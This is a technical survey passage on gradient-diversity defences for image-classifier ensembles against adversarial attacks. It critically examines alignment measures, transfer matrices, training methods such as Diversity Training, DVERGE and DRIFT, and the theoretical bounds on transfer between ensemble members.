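With cross-entropy, a member's loss gradient points exactly against the gradient of its confidence in the correct class. It therefore carries no information about which wrong class gains. In a two-pixel example with three classes, let the first member's confidence have gradient (0.5, 0) for cat and (−0.5, −1) for dog, and the second member's (0, 0.5) for cat and (−1, −0.5) for dog. The loss gradients are perpendicular. But the gradient of cat minus dog is (1, 1) for both members, so an attacker who aims for "dog" faces no diversity at all. Yang and colleagues argue for this reason that the class difference is what matters, and for each pair of members they compute

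$$\left\|\nabla_x m_i + \nabla_x m_j\right\|_2$$

where each margin $m$ is measured against that member's own runner-up. When the two runners-up differ, the sum mixes gradients towards different classes. That fits their condition for the max-margin rule, but under averaging Theorem 1 compares all members against the same wrong class.

The choice of image also affects the measured alignment. *The Scissors Effect* (2026), a study of transfer attacks, measured the cosine between a model's gradient at a clean ImageNet photograph and its gradients at slightly noisy copies. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the average was only 0.63 to 0.65. In the paper's comparison of twelve models, the noise had a standard deviation of 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 attack budget. The cosine between two members' gradients at clean images may therefore be a poor guide to their alignment at the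 images PGD reaches after its first few steps.

Some researchers measure alignment at noisy images instead. Kariyappa and Qureshi add noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.045 to CIFAR-10 images when they train with GAL, because they want low coherence throughout the region around each image. Random noise still doesn't change an image the way an attack does, and alignment measured at attacked images depends on the attack. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports average cosines under a standard momentum attack and under its own method, which is designed to exploit weaknesses that models share. Among the surrogate models used to build the attack, the cosine was 0.185 under the standard attack and 0.193 under the new one. Between surrogates and unseen targets, it was 0.024 and 0.032 respectively.

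Averages can also hide the cases that matter to an attacker. The mean cosine is 0.05 if every image has a cosine of 0.05, but also if one image in eighteen has 0.9 and the rest have 0. The theorems in *TRS* avoid this problem by using the lowest and highest cosine over all possible inputs and labels. Nobody can measure those from a sample, because the highest cosine in a test set is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

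### What counts as close to zero

In a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. This standard deviation is 0.018 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.036 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. A cosine of 0.01 on one CIFAR-10 image is therefore consistent with unrelated directions. Averaging over 1,000 such images would reduce the standard error to about 0.0006 if the directions were random, so a mean cosine of 0.02 would be small but well above chance.

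The other measures also have baselines for random directions. In 3,072 dimensions, the mean absolute cosine is about 0.014, and coherence averages about 0.015 for three members and 0.04 for ten, because ten members have more pairs. GAL is close to the logarithm of the number of pairs, which is 1.10 for three members and 3.81 for ten, so its values cannot be meaningfully compared across ensembles of different sizes.

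An ordinary ensemble of the same size and architecture is a better baseline than random directions. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* argues that independently trained networks should already have roughly perpendicular gradients, so pushing the pairwise cosines of a large ensemble towards zero may achieve no more than training the members separately. If so, a near-zero cosine is not evidence of a defence. However, the cosine of 0.185 among surrogates suggests that the gradients are not always so close to perpendicular.

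### Measuring shared failures directly

A transfer matrix directly measures how often adversarial examples transfer between ensemble members, instead of using gradients as a proxy. The evaluator attacks each member separately and tests the resulting examples on all the others. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ holds the share of examples made against member $i$ that fool member $j$, and the diagonal shows how often direct attacks succeed against each member. *TRS* reports such matrices for 50-step PGD, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.04 on CIFAR-10. Its text and caption disagree about which member the rows and columns represent. This makes individual cells ambiguous, because examples may transfer more easily in one direction than in the other.

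*Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) condenses the matrix for two members into one score. If $a^{(i,j)}$ is the accuracy of member $j$ on examples made against member $i$, the score is

$$T = a^{(1,2)} - a^{(1,1)} + a^{(2,1)} - a^{(2,2)}$$

A high score means that attacks transfer poorly. Suppose each member of one ensemble has 0% accuracy on adversarial examples made against it and 60% on those made against the other member, while in a second ensemble the figures are 40% and 55%. The scores are 120 and 30 points, so the first ensemble looks far better, even though direct attacks defeat both of its members. Based on tests on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255, the paper concludes that a robust ensemble needs members that withstand direct attacks as well as low transfer between them.

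The matrix also leaves out perturbations aimed at several members at once, which may exist within the budget even when examples made against one member never fool another. To include them, an evaluator can attack the whole ensemble and record which members fail on each image. If members $i$ and $j$ fail on shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the images and fail together on a share $p_{ij}$, the correlation between their failures is

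$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}-p_i p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

Hsu and colleagues bound this correlation in their theorem on majority votes. The collaboration rating in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* is instead the share of images on which all members make the same mistake, divided by the product of their separate failure rates. Two members that each fail on 20% of images would fail together on 4% if they were independent. If they fail together on 10%, always agreeing on the wrong class, the correlation is 0.375 and the rating is 2.5.

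Both figures depend on the attack. *TREND* (2020), which builds ensembles from members with low transferability, found that an attack along the ensemble's average gradient can follow one member almost entirely, because that member dominates the average. Combining the members' gradient directions more equally made the attack up to 1.56 times as successful without extra computation. An evaluator using the weaker attack would have missed many of the members' shared failures.

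Another measure, gradient-aligned adversarial subspace analysis, counts the directions in which perturbing an input causes a misclassification. It builds $k$ mutually perpendicular perturbations that all partly follow the sign of the gradient, and tests each one. Keeping them perpendicular weakens each perturbation, because it then agrees with the gradient's sign on only some of the input values (75% at $k$ = 4 and 56% at $k$ = 64). Kariyappa and Qureshi ran this test on CIFAR-10 at three perturbation sizes from 0.03 to 0.09 and found fewer successful directions in an ensemble they had trained for diversity than in an ordinary one. Since each perturbation is a single step, the count omits any adversarial example that only an iterative attack would find.

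### Margins in confidences, raw scores and pixels

The logit margin is the confidence margin's counterpart in raw scores, which researchers also call logits:

$$\phi(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} z_k(x)$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score for class $k$ and $y$ is the correct class. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes the logit margin, a property of the network's output, from the distance between the image and the decision boundary, which lies in the input space. The attacker has to cover that distance, and dividing the logit margin by the length of its gradient gives a linear estimate of it:

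$$d(x) \approx \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\nabla_x \phi(x)\|_q}$$

with $q$ = 2 for an L2 attacker and $q$ = 1 for an L-infinity attacker.

Temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by a positive constant $T$, shows why it matters to divide the margin by the length of its gradient. Setting $T$ = 0.5 doubles the scores, as in the earlier example of a member that gives cat 0.8 and dog 0.2, but no value of $T$ moves that member's decision boundary. Suppose the member's logit margin is 1.39 before scaling and is linear in the image, with a gradient of length 2. The boundary is then at a distance of 0.69.

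| Temperature | Confidence in cat | Confidence margin | Logit margin | Logit margin ÷ its gradient | Confidence margin ÷ its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 2.77 | 0.69 | 1.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.99 | 5.55 | 0.69 | 16.0 |

The confidence margin triples from top to bottom and the logit margin grows eightfold, while the attacker's task stays the same. Dividing the confidence margin by its gradient makes the measurement worse. At a temperature of 0.25, the estimated distance is 23 times the real distance.

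Changing the temperature can move an ensemble's decision boundary even though it leaves each member's boundary in place. In the opening example, where three members classify an image of a cat, averaging gives "dog". With a temperature of 0.25 on all three, the averages become 0.42 for cat, 0.32 for dog and 0.26 for deer, so the ensemble answers "cat". Each member still gives the same answer as before, but its confidences are sharper, which brings averaging closer to a majority vote.

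*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) uses a different divisor. A network's last layer computes each raw score as a linear function of internal features, with one weight vector $w_k$ per class. The gap between the scores of two classes $i$ and $j$, divided by $\|w_i - w_j\|_q$, is therefore the exact distance in feature space to the boundary between them. If all these weight differences have about the same length, the logit margin alone ranks images by that distance. It may not rank them by distance in pixels, because the earlier layers may stretch some changes and shrink others.

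### How well the measures predict attacks

The best result for the cosine as a predictor of transfer comes from Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*. They inserted denoising autoencoders at up to three points in one small MNIST network. They attacked the version with all three autoencoders and tested the resulting adversarial examples on six versions with one or two. Across those six, the correlation between gradient cosine and transfer rate was 0.990 for FGSM and 0.997 for two stronger attacks, and they call the cosine "an almost perfect predictor".

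Those figures come from six points in two clusters. Three versions had cosines of 0.19 to 0.25 and transfer rates below 4%. The other three had cosines of 0.65 to 0.77 and much higher transfer rates, between 78% and 96% for the strongest attack. Two well-separated clusters produce a high correlation almost regardless of how the points are arranged within them, and in the low cluster the version with the highest cosine had the lowest transfer rate under FGSM. All six versions shared the same underlying network. Adam and colleagues then trained sixteen pairs of networks, half to have perpendicular gradients and half to have parallel ones. The median rate of what they call relevant transfer was about 17% for the perpendicular pairs and 92% for the parallel pairs. This is better evidence that alignment matters, though again only at the extremes and on MNIST.

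*On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) offers weaker support from another setting. It reports the cosine between surrogate and target gradients, averaged over all test images. This average fell as more nodes shared the training, in line with the paper's transfer results, but varying the models' parameters produced no distinct trend.

*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* studied the gradient diversity rating using white-box attacks. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar benchmark of clothing images, it trained five ensembles of three members each, using gradient penalties for three of the ensembles, and formed more ensembles by recombining the members. It ran FGSM on 10,000 images but PGD and a momentum attack on only 500. Ensembles with lower ratings tended to have lower attack success and lower collaboration ratings,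 but at large budgets PGD usually succeeded regardless of how the ensemble was trained. The paper counts an attack as successful only if all three members give the same wrong answer, whereas two wrong members are enough to defeat a majority vote, so the results do not show a trend in robust accuracy. The recombined ensembles also share members, so they are not independent data points.

*TREND* compared transferability between members with the ensemble's accuracy, and found that ensembles were more robust when attacks transferred poorly between their members. The perturbation budget was ε = 0.01, less than a third of the usual 8/255.

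Cosines were a much worse guide to robustness in *TRS*. One of its CIFAR-10 ensembles had training for low absolute cosines as its only defence. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM at ε = 0.02 but 0.0% under 50-step PGD at ε = 0.01. An evaluator who relied on gradients at the original images, through either cosines or a one-step attack, would have rated the ensemble highly.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether an image's logit margin predicts how easy it is to attack. They took published robust models for CIFAR-10 and the 100-class benchmark CIFAR-100, added some of their own, and estimated each test image's distance to the boundary with an attack that seeks the smallest successful L-infinity change. To check these estimates, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and further than 8/255 from the boundary with AutoAttack's robust accuracy. The two differed by an average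 of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. The Kendall rank correlation between logit margin and distance reached 0.86, which means that the image with the wider margin was also further from the boundary in about 93% of pairs. Attacking a small subset of images was then enough to estimate a model's robust accuracy.

These were single networks, nearly all adversarially trained, and the comparison was between images within one model. It does not imply that a model with wider margins is more robust than another, as the temperature example shows. Two CIFAR-10 models had much weaker correlations between the logit margin and the distance to the boundary, and both were trained with methods that try to maximise that distance.

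## Training members to have misaligned gradients

The cosine between two input gradients is differentiable, so training can lower it in the same way as it lowers the classification loss. Diversity Training, the method of Kariyappa and Qureshi, trains all the members together on the sum of two terms:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(\theta_i, x, y) + \lambda \cdot \text{GAL}$$

The first term is the members' average cross-entropy. The second, weighted by λ, is the gradient alignment loss, the smooth substitute for the largest pairwise cosine similarity between the members' gradients.

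In each training step, every member classifies the same batch of images. Backpropagation computes the gradient of each member's loss with respect to the pixels, so an ensemble of five has five input gradients per image. The ten pairwise cosines between these gradients determine GAL, and the optimiser then adjusts the parameters of all five members to reduce $L$.

Kariyappa and Qureshi chose λ = 0.5 by experiment to balance clean accuracy and robustness. With five members, going from identical to perpendicular gradients lowers GAL from 3.30 to 2.30, and so lowers $L$ by 0.5. The average cross-entropy rises by that much if every member's confidence in the correct class drops from 1 to 0.61, so reducing the penalty can outweigh a fair loss of accuracy.

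### Differentiating a gradient

Lowering a cosine during training requires calculating how each member's input gradient changes with its parameters. This is a second derivative of the loss, taken once with respect to the pixels and once with respect to the parameters. ResNet-20, a small residual network common in CIFAR-10 experiments, has about 270,000 parameters, so the full set of these derivatives for one image would have about 830 million entries. Software avoids computing them all by backpropagating through the calculation of the input gradient. This gives the effect of each parameter on GAL directly but takes more time and memory than ordinary training.

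Training members to have misaligned gradients is much slower than ordinary training. In *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), training three ordinary ResNet-20 members on CIFAR-10 took 1.0 hour, and training three with GAL took 7.5 hours. *Adversarial Defence by Diversified Simultaneous Training of Deep Ensembles* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2021) penalised the plain sum of the cosines instead. One pass through the CIFAR-100 training images took 54 seconds for three ordinary members and 703 seconds with the penalty.

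The penalty also affects the choice of activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, outputs zero for every negative input, so its derivative there is also zero. Kariyappa and Qureshi report that this leaves many exact zeros in the input gradients. The dot product inside each cosine multiplies two members' derivatives pixel by pixel, so the training signal each derivative receives is proportional to the other derivative. If member B's derivative for a pixel is zero, member A receives no signal from that pixel. If the zero comes from inactive units, a small change to B's parameters will not change it.

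They therefore switched to Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of discarding them, so its derivative never vanishes.

### Results against transfer attacks

Kariyappa and Qureshi assume an attacker who knows the target's architecture and training data but not its parameters. They built both the target and the attacker's substitute as ensembles of five members with the same architecture, and generated adversarial examples by raising the substitute's average loss. They used an ensemble as the substitute because its adversarial examples transferred better than a single network's.

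For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. Accuracy under attack, in per cent, was as follows:

| Attack on the substitute | Ordinary, ε = 0.03 | Diverse, ε = 0.03 | Ordinary, ε = 0.09 | Diverse, ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.8 | 58.4 | 13.1 | 32.4 |
| FGSM after a random step | 25.7 | 64.3 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Iterative FGSM | 8.6 | 67.7 | 3.2 | 44.2 |
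| Momentum FGSM | 10.2 | 50.0 | 6.3 | 11.7 |
| PGD with a margin loss | 18.7 | 53.2 | 10.2 | 25.4 |

Iterative FGSM takes ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, and the momentum version follows a running average of the gradients. Accuracy rose most against iterative FGSM, from 8.6% to 67.7%, but this overstates the defence's strength. Iterative FGSM did less damage to the diverse ensemble than a single FGSM step, presumably because its ten steps fitted the perturbation too closely to the substitute model. Against the momentum attack, which transferred best, accuracy rose from 10.2% to 50.0%. At the larger budget, the same attack reduced the diverse ensemble's accuracy to 11.7%.

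The other ensembles showed the same pattern. For an ensemble of small convolutional networks, the lowest accuracy across the five attacks at ε = 0.03 rose from 8.8% to 35.0%. For an ensemble that mixed four architectures, it rose from 10.6% to 42.4%, with a loss of only 1.5 points of clean accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the lowest accuracy rose from 0.7% to 16.9%.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to the penalty. Kariyappa and Qureshi mention noisy training images only for the diverse ensembles, and training on noise can itself make a network less sensitive to small changes. None of the ensembles they compare had the noise without the penalty, so the results cannot separate the two effects.

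Ensemble Adversarial Training, an existing method, also did better than Diversity Training. It trains the members on FGSM examples made against a fixed, pretrained network. Its lowest accuracy on ResNet-20 at ε = 0.03 was 65.9%, against 50.0% for Diversity Training, and its clean accuracy was higher, at 87.9%. Using both methods together raised the lowest accuracy to 71.3% but reduced clean accuracy to 84.7%.

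All of these claims concern transfer attacks. Kariyappa and Qureshi did not test the ensemble against an attacker who can differentiate it directly, or claim that it would withstand one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues later ran such an attack on a five-member version, and the ensemble's accuracy was 0.5% at ε = 0.03.

### Equal angles and equal gradient lengths

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations*, aimed to extend gradient diversity to white-box attacks. They assume an attacker who must lower every member's score for the predicted class by at least δ. If the gradients of all $k$ members have the same length and every pair meets at the same angle, the perturbation must be at least as long as the linear radius for members with equal margins, with δ in place of the margin. They describe the improvement in robustness as certified,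 but their derivation replaces each member with its first-order approximation, so the guarantee does not extend to networks whose gradients change direction as the input changes.

Their training method, which they call joint gradient phase and magnitude regularisation, adds two penalties to the cross-entropy. One pulls every pairwise cosine towards $-1/(k-1)$, the lowest value that all the pairs can share:

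$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(c_{ij}+\frac{1}{k-1}\right)^2$$

The other penalises differences in length between the members' gradients at the same image. Suppose two members with perpendicular gradients both have a margin of 0.6, but one gradient has length 1 and the other length 5. The attacker needs a step of 0.235 to overturn their average. A step along the longer gradient alone would need to be 0.240, so diversity barely helps.

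Dabouei and colleagues found the same weakness in trained ensembles. They used DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, on CIFAR-10 ensembles trained without the length penalty. Successful attacks fooled on average only 37% of the members in an ensemble of three and 34% in an ensemble of four, or little more than one member in each case. The share of members fooled rose as they increased the weight of the length penalty.

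With both penalties, the measured cosines were negative and close to the target, though the gap widened with more members. The smallest successful L2 change DeepFool found for a four-member ensemble on CIFAR-10 was 2.5 times as large as for its most robust member. The linear estimate gives a factor of 2 for perpendicular gradients. But DeepFool follows gradients, and a better attack might have found smaller changes. In the other white-box tests, PGD and two similar attacks ran for only ten steps, though two slower attacks ran for 1,000.

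They criticise GAL for ignoring gradient length, as any penalty that uses only cosines does. They also argue that GAL makes training unstable because it pushes the cosine between every pair of gradients towards −1, which not all pairs can reach when there are three or more gradients. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of the classification error was as high as 5.3 percentage points with GAL, compared with 0.7 for their own method.

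The instability is real, but the explanation for it is doubtful. The pairwise cosines cannot sum to less than $-k/2$, and for a given sum LogSumExp is smallest when they are all equal. GAL therefore reaches its minimum at the arrangement that Dabouei and colleagues aim for, with every cosine at $-1/(k-1)$. Another possible cause is the ReLU activation function. GAL's designers had abandoned it, but Dabouei and colleagues describe all their networks as using it, which may include the ones they trained with GAL, though their own method evidently trained well enough with ReLU.

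### Different features instead of different gradients

Gradients can also diverge when members learn to recognise a class by different features. Huang and colleagues encourage this with a modified version of dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training. They sort the 512 units in each member's last hidden layer into bands by how strongly the units respond to the input. They then assign each member its own band from among those with the most units. The member keeps units in that band with a probability of 0.9 and other units with a probability of at most 0.1. Their full method combines this dropout with the penalty on the summed cosines.

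On CIFAR-100, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18 members had 2.9% accuracy under ten-step white-box PGD at ε = 0.02. Adding only the gradient penalty gave 2.5%, adding only the dropout gave 22.4%, and adding both gave 29.9%.

The penalty multiplied the training time by thirteen and achieved nothing without the dropout, but this is limited evidence against gradient diversity because a stronger penalty might have worked. Huang and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of only 0.01. Relative to each member's own cross-entropy, it pushed on each pair of gradients about a fiftieth as hard as GAL would at λ = 0.5.

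The transfer results have a different problem. In one test, the attacker used a substitute ensemble of ordinary VGG-16 networks, and PGD at ε = 0.02 reduced the five-member target's accuracy to 42.8%. In the other, the attacker knew about the defence and trained ResNet-34 substitutes with it, and the target's accuracy was 77.6%. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the ordinary substitute, so the target's true accuracy against an informed attacker is at most 42.8%. The defended substitutes most likely had gradients that guided the attack poorly. If so, the target may have the same defect, because it was trained in the same way.

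DVERGE, a method by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, directly targets the members' weaknesses. It builds on the idea that networks rely partly on non-robust features, patterns that help predict the class but mean nothing to a person and change under tiny perturbations. Members trained on the same images tend to learn the same non-robust features, so DVERGE tries to make each member rely on different ones.

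Suppose the training data include a photograph of a cat, $x$, and one of a dog, $x_s$. For member $i$, the method looks for an image $z$ that stays close to the dog but produces the same activity as the cat in one of the member's hidden layers, $f_i^l$:

$$\min_{z} \left\|f_i^l(z)-f_i^l(x)\right\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z-x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

$z$ still looks like a dog to a person, but member $i$ should classify it as a cat because it contains the non-robust features that member uses to recognise this cat. The other members then train on $z$ with the label "dog", so they learn not to rely on those features. Each member in turn is used to generate such images, and the method picks a new hidden layer at random for each pass through the data.

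Unlike adversarial training, DVERGE never trains a member on images made against that member. Each member can keep its own fragile features as long as the others do not share them, which helps preserve clean accuracy. DVERGE needs no second derivatives, but finding $z$ takes ten PGD steps for every member and batch. Training three members took 10.5 hours, longer than with GAL.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods in a strict transfer test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They made 30 adversarial versions of each image, using three substitute ensembles, five attack runs and two losses, and counted the image as correct only if the target classified all 30 correctly. Ordinary ensembles scored zero at ε = 0.03. They then repeated the test with substitutes that they had trained with the target's own defence:

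| Defence and number of members | Clean accuracy (%) | Ordinary substitutes (%) | Substitutes with the same defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity Training, 3 | 88.3 | 39.8 | 13.8 |
| Diversity Training, 5 | 91.1 | 33.3 | 9.2 |
| Diversity Training, 8 | 92.4 | 21.7 | 5.4 |
| DVERGE, 3 | 91.3 | 51.0 | 23.8 |
| DVERGE, 5 | 91.9 | 55.0 | 26.7 |
| DVERGE, 8 | 91.1 | 65.0 | 32.0 |

As expected, the better-informed attacker does more damage here. Both defences lose at least half their accuracy, which means much of their apparent robustness depended on the attacker using the wrong kind of substitute. Kariyappa and Qureshi give the architecture and training data of their own substitute ensemble but do not say whether they trained it for diversity.

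Diversity Training also gets worse as the ensemble grows, although the linear radius predicts the opposite. The weight λ may be the cause. At a fixed λ, the pressure on each pair of gradients, relative to a member's own cross-entropy, is proportional to $1/(N-1)$, so it is 3.5 times weaker with eight members than with three. The rise in clean accuracy from 88.3% to 92.4% fits this explanation, because a weaker penalty interferes less with learning.

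GAL can also leave one pair of members aligned, because it behaves more like an average than a maximum. In a three-member ensemble trained with GAL, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found two members that shared more than 80% of their adversarial examples at ε = 0.03. In a three-member DVERGE ensemble, only 3% to 6% transferred between members. But when they trained five members with DVERGE and a larger budget for $z$, 79% of the examples made against one member fooled one of the others.

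### Diverging filters in front of one classifier

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) applies gradient diversity to large pretrained classifiers without retraining them. It places four small filters in front of a classifier. Each filter passes the image through two convolutional layers and adds the result to the original. Each filter forms one ensemble member with the shared classifier. The system picks one member at random each time it classifies an image, instead of combining the members' outputs.

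The filters train on a weighted sum of four losses:

- Cross-entropy on clean images, averaged over the four filters (weight 1).
- Jacobian separation (weight 0.5). For a random direction in the filters' output, this loss compares the input changes that would move each filter's output most in that direction, and penalises the squared cosine between them.
- Logit separation (weight 0.5), which makes the same comparison for random combinations of the classifier's raw scores. It also compares each filtered version with the unfiltered classifier.
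- Cross-entropy on PGD examples made against the unfiltered classifier, taking whichever filter does worst (weight 1).

Squaring the cosines pushes the gradients towards being perpendicular. The random directions improve on the loss gradient that GAL uses because they cover changes towards any class, not just away from the correct one.

The theoretical guarantee behind the method is too strong. Guesmi and Shafique state that the probability of an attack made against one filter succeeding against another is at most a constant times the squared cosine between their gradients, which would make it zero when the gradients are perpendicular. Their proof sketch uses a first-order approximation and assumes that the remaining curvature changes only the constant, but curvature can lower the second filter's margin even when the cosine is zero. *TRS* proves that perpendicular gradients do not ensure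 low transferability unless the models are also smooth.

They tested DRIFT on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Classifier | Clean | PGD, ignoring the filters | Adaptive PGD | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 84.7 | 76.2 | 53.8 | 50.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 81.0 | 76.8 | 50.4 | 49.7 |
| DeiT-S | 82.4 | 76.7 | 48.2 | 48.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.5 | 74.7 | 56.7 | 54.9 |

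The attacks in the last two columns are adaptive. They differentiate through the filters and average the gradient over several random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. Guesmi and Shafique also ran a version that computed gradients as if each filter left the image unchanged. This gave higher accuracies, such as 60.2% for ResNet-v2 under PGD, which they highlight in their text. But the filters are differentiable, so this version only discards information the attacker could have used, and the lower figures are the better measure of robustness.

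The separation losses greatly improved robustness to adaptive PGD in this test. Without them, ResNet-v2 kept 75.7% under PGD that ignored the filters but only 3.7% under adaptive PGD. Jacobian separation alone raised the adaptive figure to 39.8%, logit separation alone raised it to 47.6%, and the two together raised it to 53.8%.

These numbers probably come from a small sample. Many of the percentages in the paper, including every one for ResNet-v2 behind JPEG compression, are whole multiples of 1/189, which suggests a test set of 189 images. With that many images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 points.

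Guesmi and Shafique also looked for gradient masking. They confirmed that the gradients do not vanish and that they match the measured slope of the loss over very short distances. They plotted the loss around an image and found a smooth, almost flat surface, but the plot extends only 3/255 along each of two random directions of unit length. An attacker who can change every value of a 224-by-224 colour photograph by 4/255 can move it an L2 distance of 6.1, several hundred times as far. Most networks have a nearly flat loss over such a short random step, whether or not their gradients are useful to an attacker.

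The number of draws matters more. The adaptive attack averaged five random draws per step, and five draws from four filters miss at least one filter about 77% of the time. Guesmi and Shafique found that ViT-B/16's accuracy under adaptive PGD at ε = 4/255 was 57.6% with five draws, 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with twenty. At 8/255 it fell from 37.5% to 18.5%. Instead of sampling, an attacker can run each of the four filters once, which gives the exact average with less computation than five draws.

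## Gradient alignment, smoothness and the transfer of attacks between members

A cosine penalty controls the members' gradients at the images where training measures them, but it doesn't limit how quickly those gradients change direction nearby. Two members can therefore have perpendicular gradients at almost every input and still share nearly the same decision boundary, in which case most attacks on one will also fool the other.

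### Perpendicular gradients, matching boundaries

Suppose that an input has only two values, $u$ and $v$, and let $s(u)$ be a zigzag line that rises and falls with slope 1 between −0.01 and 0.01. Two members have these margins over the only wrong class:

$$m_1 = v - s(u), \qquad m_2 = v + s(u)$$

The two members' gradients are (−1, 1) and (1, 1) where the zigzag rises, and they swap where it falls. Their cosine is therefore 0 everywhere except at the corners, where the gradients are undefined. Yet member 1's decision boundary is $v = s(u)$ and member 2's is $v = -s(u)$, so both lie within 0.01 of the line $v = 0$.

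Suppose PGD attacks member 1 from $v$ = 0.6, where both margins are about 0.6. The first short step has no effect on member 2, as expected from the cosine. But within a distance of about 0.03 the path crosses a corner, and member 1's gradient turns by 90 degrees. From then on PGD zigzags too, with a net movement straight down towards $v = 0$ that lowers both margins equally. Member 1 fails at $v$ = 0.01 and member 2 at $v$ = −0.01, so an attack that goes 0.02 past member 1's failure point fools both.

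The linear radius is 0.42 for each member alone and 0.60 for their average, an apparent gain of 41% from diversity. But the true distances are 0.59 for each member and 0.60 for the average.

Smoothness rules out this construction. Each member's gradient changes by a vector of length 2 across a tooth, over a distance of 0.02, so it has to change at a rate of at least 100 per unit of distance. A lower rate requires wider teeth. If the teeth were a hundred times as large, a rate of a few units would be enough, but the boundaries would be up to 2 apart and the members really would differ. *TRS* illustrates the same point with a sketch.

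### Bounds on transfer

The paper's theorems concern an attack on member $F$ that someone then tries on member $G$. In the targeted version, the attack transfers if both members classify the original image correctly and both give the altered image the attacker's chosen label, $y_t$. The probability of this is at least

$$(1-\alpha) - (\eta_F+\eta_G) - \frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha)+c_F(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\epsilon} - \frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\epsilon}\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}}$$

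- $\alpha$ is an upper limit on how often the attack fails against $F$.
- $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ are the members' error rates on clean images.
- $\epsilon$ is the L2 perturbation budget.
- $S_{\min}$ is the lowest cosine between the members' loss gradients over all inputs and labels. The square root is the straight-line distance between two gradients of length 1 at that cosine.
- $c_F$ and $c_G$ describe how far the perturbation must move along each member's gradient to make $y_t$ the winning label.

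Write $\ell_F(x,y)$ for $F$'s loss on image $x$ if the label were $y$, and $x'$ for the altered image. Then

$$c_F = \max_x \frac{\min_y \ell_F(x',y)-\ell_F(x,y_t)+\beta\epsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y_t)\|_2}, \qquad c_G = \min_x \frac{\min_y \ell_G(x',y)-\ell_G(x,y_t)-\beta\epsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y_t)\|_2}$$

Here β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes, whereas in Theorem 1 it limits the gradients of the confidences. The bound rises with the cosine, and for a given cosine it rises as the members become smoother. *TRS* concludes that cosines matter more for smooth members.

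As a guarantee, however, the bound is very weak. It does not guarantee any transfer even when $F$ and $G$ are copies of the same network, where every successful attack transfers. In that case the cosine is 1 and the last term vanishes. But $c_F$ is a maximum over all images and $c_G$ is a minimum, and the β terms push them further apart, so $c_F$ is at least as large as $c_G$. With a perfect attack and no errors on clean images, the bound is therefore $1 - (\epsilon + c_F)/(\epsilon + c_G)$, which cannot exceed zero. Errors and failed attacks lower it further.

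The upper bound on the same probability is

$$\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S_{\max}}{2}}\right)-\beta\epsilon^2}$$

where $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the members' average losses on clean images, $B$ is the greatest length of either loss gradient, $S_{\max}$ is the highest cosine over all inputs and labels, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either member assigns to the label $y_t$. The square root reflects the attacker's need to compromise between two harmful directions. At a cosine of 0 it equals 0.71, the same factor that appears in the linear radius for perpendicular gradients.

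The bound holds only if the denominator is positive, and it is informative only if the denominator exceeds the sum of the average losses. Generous assumptions would be average losses of 0.1, gradients no longer than 1, and an $\ell_{\min}$ of 3, which means that neither member ever gives $y_t$ more than 5% confidence. These are the resulting limits on transfer:

| L2 budget | β | Highest cosine 1 | Highest cosine 0 |
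|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 26.7% | 22.3% |
| 0.5 | 10 | no bound | no bound |
| 1.0 | 1 | no bound | 68.3% |

Making the gradients perpendicular changes the bound on transfer only slightly at the smaller budget, while whether a bound exists depends on smoothness. At an L2 budget of 1.74, the length of a perturbation that changes every input value by 8/255, there is no bound even when β is 1, whatever the cosine between the gradients.

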